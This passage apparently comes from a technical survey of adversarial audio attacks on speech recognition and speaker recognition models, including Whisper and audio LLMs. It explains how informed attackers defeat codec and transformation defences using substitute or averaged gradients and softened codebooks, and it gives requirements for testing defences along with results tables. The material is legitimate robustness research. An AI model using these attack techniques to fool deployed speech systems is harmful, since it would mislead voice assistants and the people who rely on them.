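Suppose the vectors have one component, the entries are 0 and 1, and $r$ is 0.4. The real codec outputs 0, with a derivative of 0. With $\tau = 1$, the average is 0.45 and its derivative is about 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, the average is 0.12, much closer to the real output, and the derivative is about 2.1. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1, so it starts with a smooth function and ends with one close to the real codec. The final test always uses the real codec.

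### Testing against an informed attacker

A defence that stops existing adversarial examples may still fail against attackers who know about it. Testing it against such attackers has several requirements.

1. The attack must include the defence. To beat *WaveGuard*, for example, the attacker minimises the loss for the target phrase on both $x+\delta$ and $g(x+\delta)$, so that the two transcripts agree.
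2. The tester should try more than one gradient, including a substitute built for this particular defence, as well as attacks that need only the model's outputs. If the defence is random, the gradient has to be an average over enough draws.
3. The tester should raise the distortion limit until the defence fails, and report the level at which this happens. If even a very loud perturbation fails, the attack itself is probably broken.
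4. The informed attack should do at least as much damage as the uninformed one at the same limit. If knowing about the defence makes an attacker weaker, the gradient is misleading them.
5. As in any attack experiment, random noise at the same limit has to do much less damage.
6. The test should also report what the defence costs on clean speech. For a detector, this includes false alarms, because a voice assistant receives far more ordinary commands than attacks.

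### How the defences fared

*WaveGuard* includes such a test. The researchers could break rounding and filtering with the identity gradient, but it failed for mel inversion and linear predictive coding. Linear predictive coding keeps only the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then rebuilds speech by passing noise through that filter. The researchers wrote differentiable versions of both transformations and of resampling. The table gives detection accuracy for attacks on DeepSpeech. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

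| Transformation | Accuracy, uninformed attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker | Informed attacker's peak distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| resampling | 100% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | −29.4 dB |
| the same, with a higher limit | – | 50% | −16.7 dB |
| mel inversion | 100% | 95.5% | −29.4 dB |
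| the same, with a higher limit | – | 50% | −15.1 dB |

Without any defence, the attack needed a perturbation of only −45.3 dB. Filtering barely increased the perturbation required, while mel inversion made it about 30 times as large. The researchers point out that a targeted attack on speech has to produce the target output at every moment, both with and without the transformation, which is harder than fooling an image classifier twice.

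They also suggest that mel inversion removes perturbations because it keeps only what matters for hearing speech, but this can't be the whole reason. DeepSpeech computes its own input from mel bands, so if the inversion were perfect and used the same bands, the model would receive the same numbers as before and the attack would still work. The protection must come largely from errors in the inversion and differences between the two sets of bands. The researchers note that estimating magnitudes and phases distorts the features. An attacker who can predict those errors better may need a perturbation below −15.1 dB, which is only the level that one 5,000-step attack reached.

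In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the sound with differentiable neural vocoders to recover the right transcript rather than detect the attack. They tested attacks with and without a chosen target phrase. In one test without a target phrase, the MelGAN vocoder only reduced the word error rate (WER) from 87.9% to 84.2%. Adding random noise to the mel spectrogram before the vocoder reduced it to 52.4%, but it rose to 63.3% when the attacker averaged five gradients. The added noise also raised the WER on clean speech from 11.0% to 16.0%.

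A second vocoder, WaveGAN, did much better without added noise, with a WER of 39.2% compared with 85.6% for the undefended model. WaveGAN takes a random input, which makes the attacker's gradient vary from step to step. The attack was ordinary projected gradient descent, so some of this protection might also disappear if the attacker averaged the gradient.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 transformations as defences for speaker recognition systems. Most became ineffective once attackers knew about them. Attackers easily beat MP3 and AAC compression with a variable bit rate, which changes the audio very little, by treating the codec as the identity function when computing gradients. With a constant bit rate, this method still often succeeded when the perturbation size was unlimited, but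 the perturbations were 18 to 20 dB louder than those of an uninformed attack. The method didn't improve attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size. Chen and colleagues found that constant-bit-rate codecs are much further from the identity function and concluded that an attacker needs a better substitute, so they don't treat these codecs as proven defences.

The 2026 experiment by Prescott and colleagues shows what a better substitute can do. The table gives Whisper's WER after re-encoding.

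| Codec | Uninformed attack, limit 0.001 | Identity gradient with averaging, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

For the three neural codecs at the bottom, the informed attacker did less damage than the uninformed one, even with five times the limit. This is the warning sign described in the fourth requirement. Prescott and colleagues found that the identity gradient barely changed the loss it was supposed to increase. Their softened codebook increased the loss much more and generally produced the highest error rates of the three attacks.

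Under uninformed attacks, a medium number of codebooks gave the lowest WER, because using fewer damaged the speech and using more preserved the perturbation. This advantage largely disappeared when the attack used the softened gradient. The attack was not tuned for each codec, so even these results may overstate the protection.

Attackers can also exploit the codec. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) creates perturbations in a neural codec's internal code, where they tend to survive compression, and concludes that compression is better seen as an attack surface than as a defence. Similarly, in *DRIFT* (2025), the accuracy of image classifiers protected by JPEG compression fell close to zero against informed attackers.

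Adversarial training changes the model itself by adding adversarial examples to the training data, and it doesn't depend on hiding a gradient. In Chen and colleagues' speaker experiments, it raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 0% to 53.8% but lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 99.1% to 95.7%. Combining it with smoothing or resampling the audio reduced accuracy under attack to about 44%.

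The best combination paired adversarial training with a defence that randomly grouped similar frames after the front end and averaged their features. It scored 85.5% under the same attack and 97.8% on clean recordings. When the researchers tuned the attack's settings, the combination's lead over adversarial training alone shrank from about 32 percentage points to about 14.
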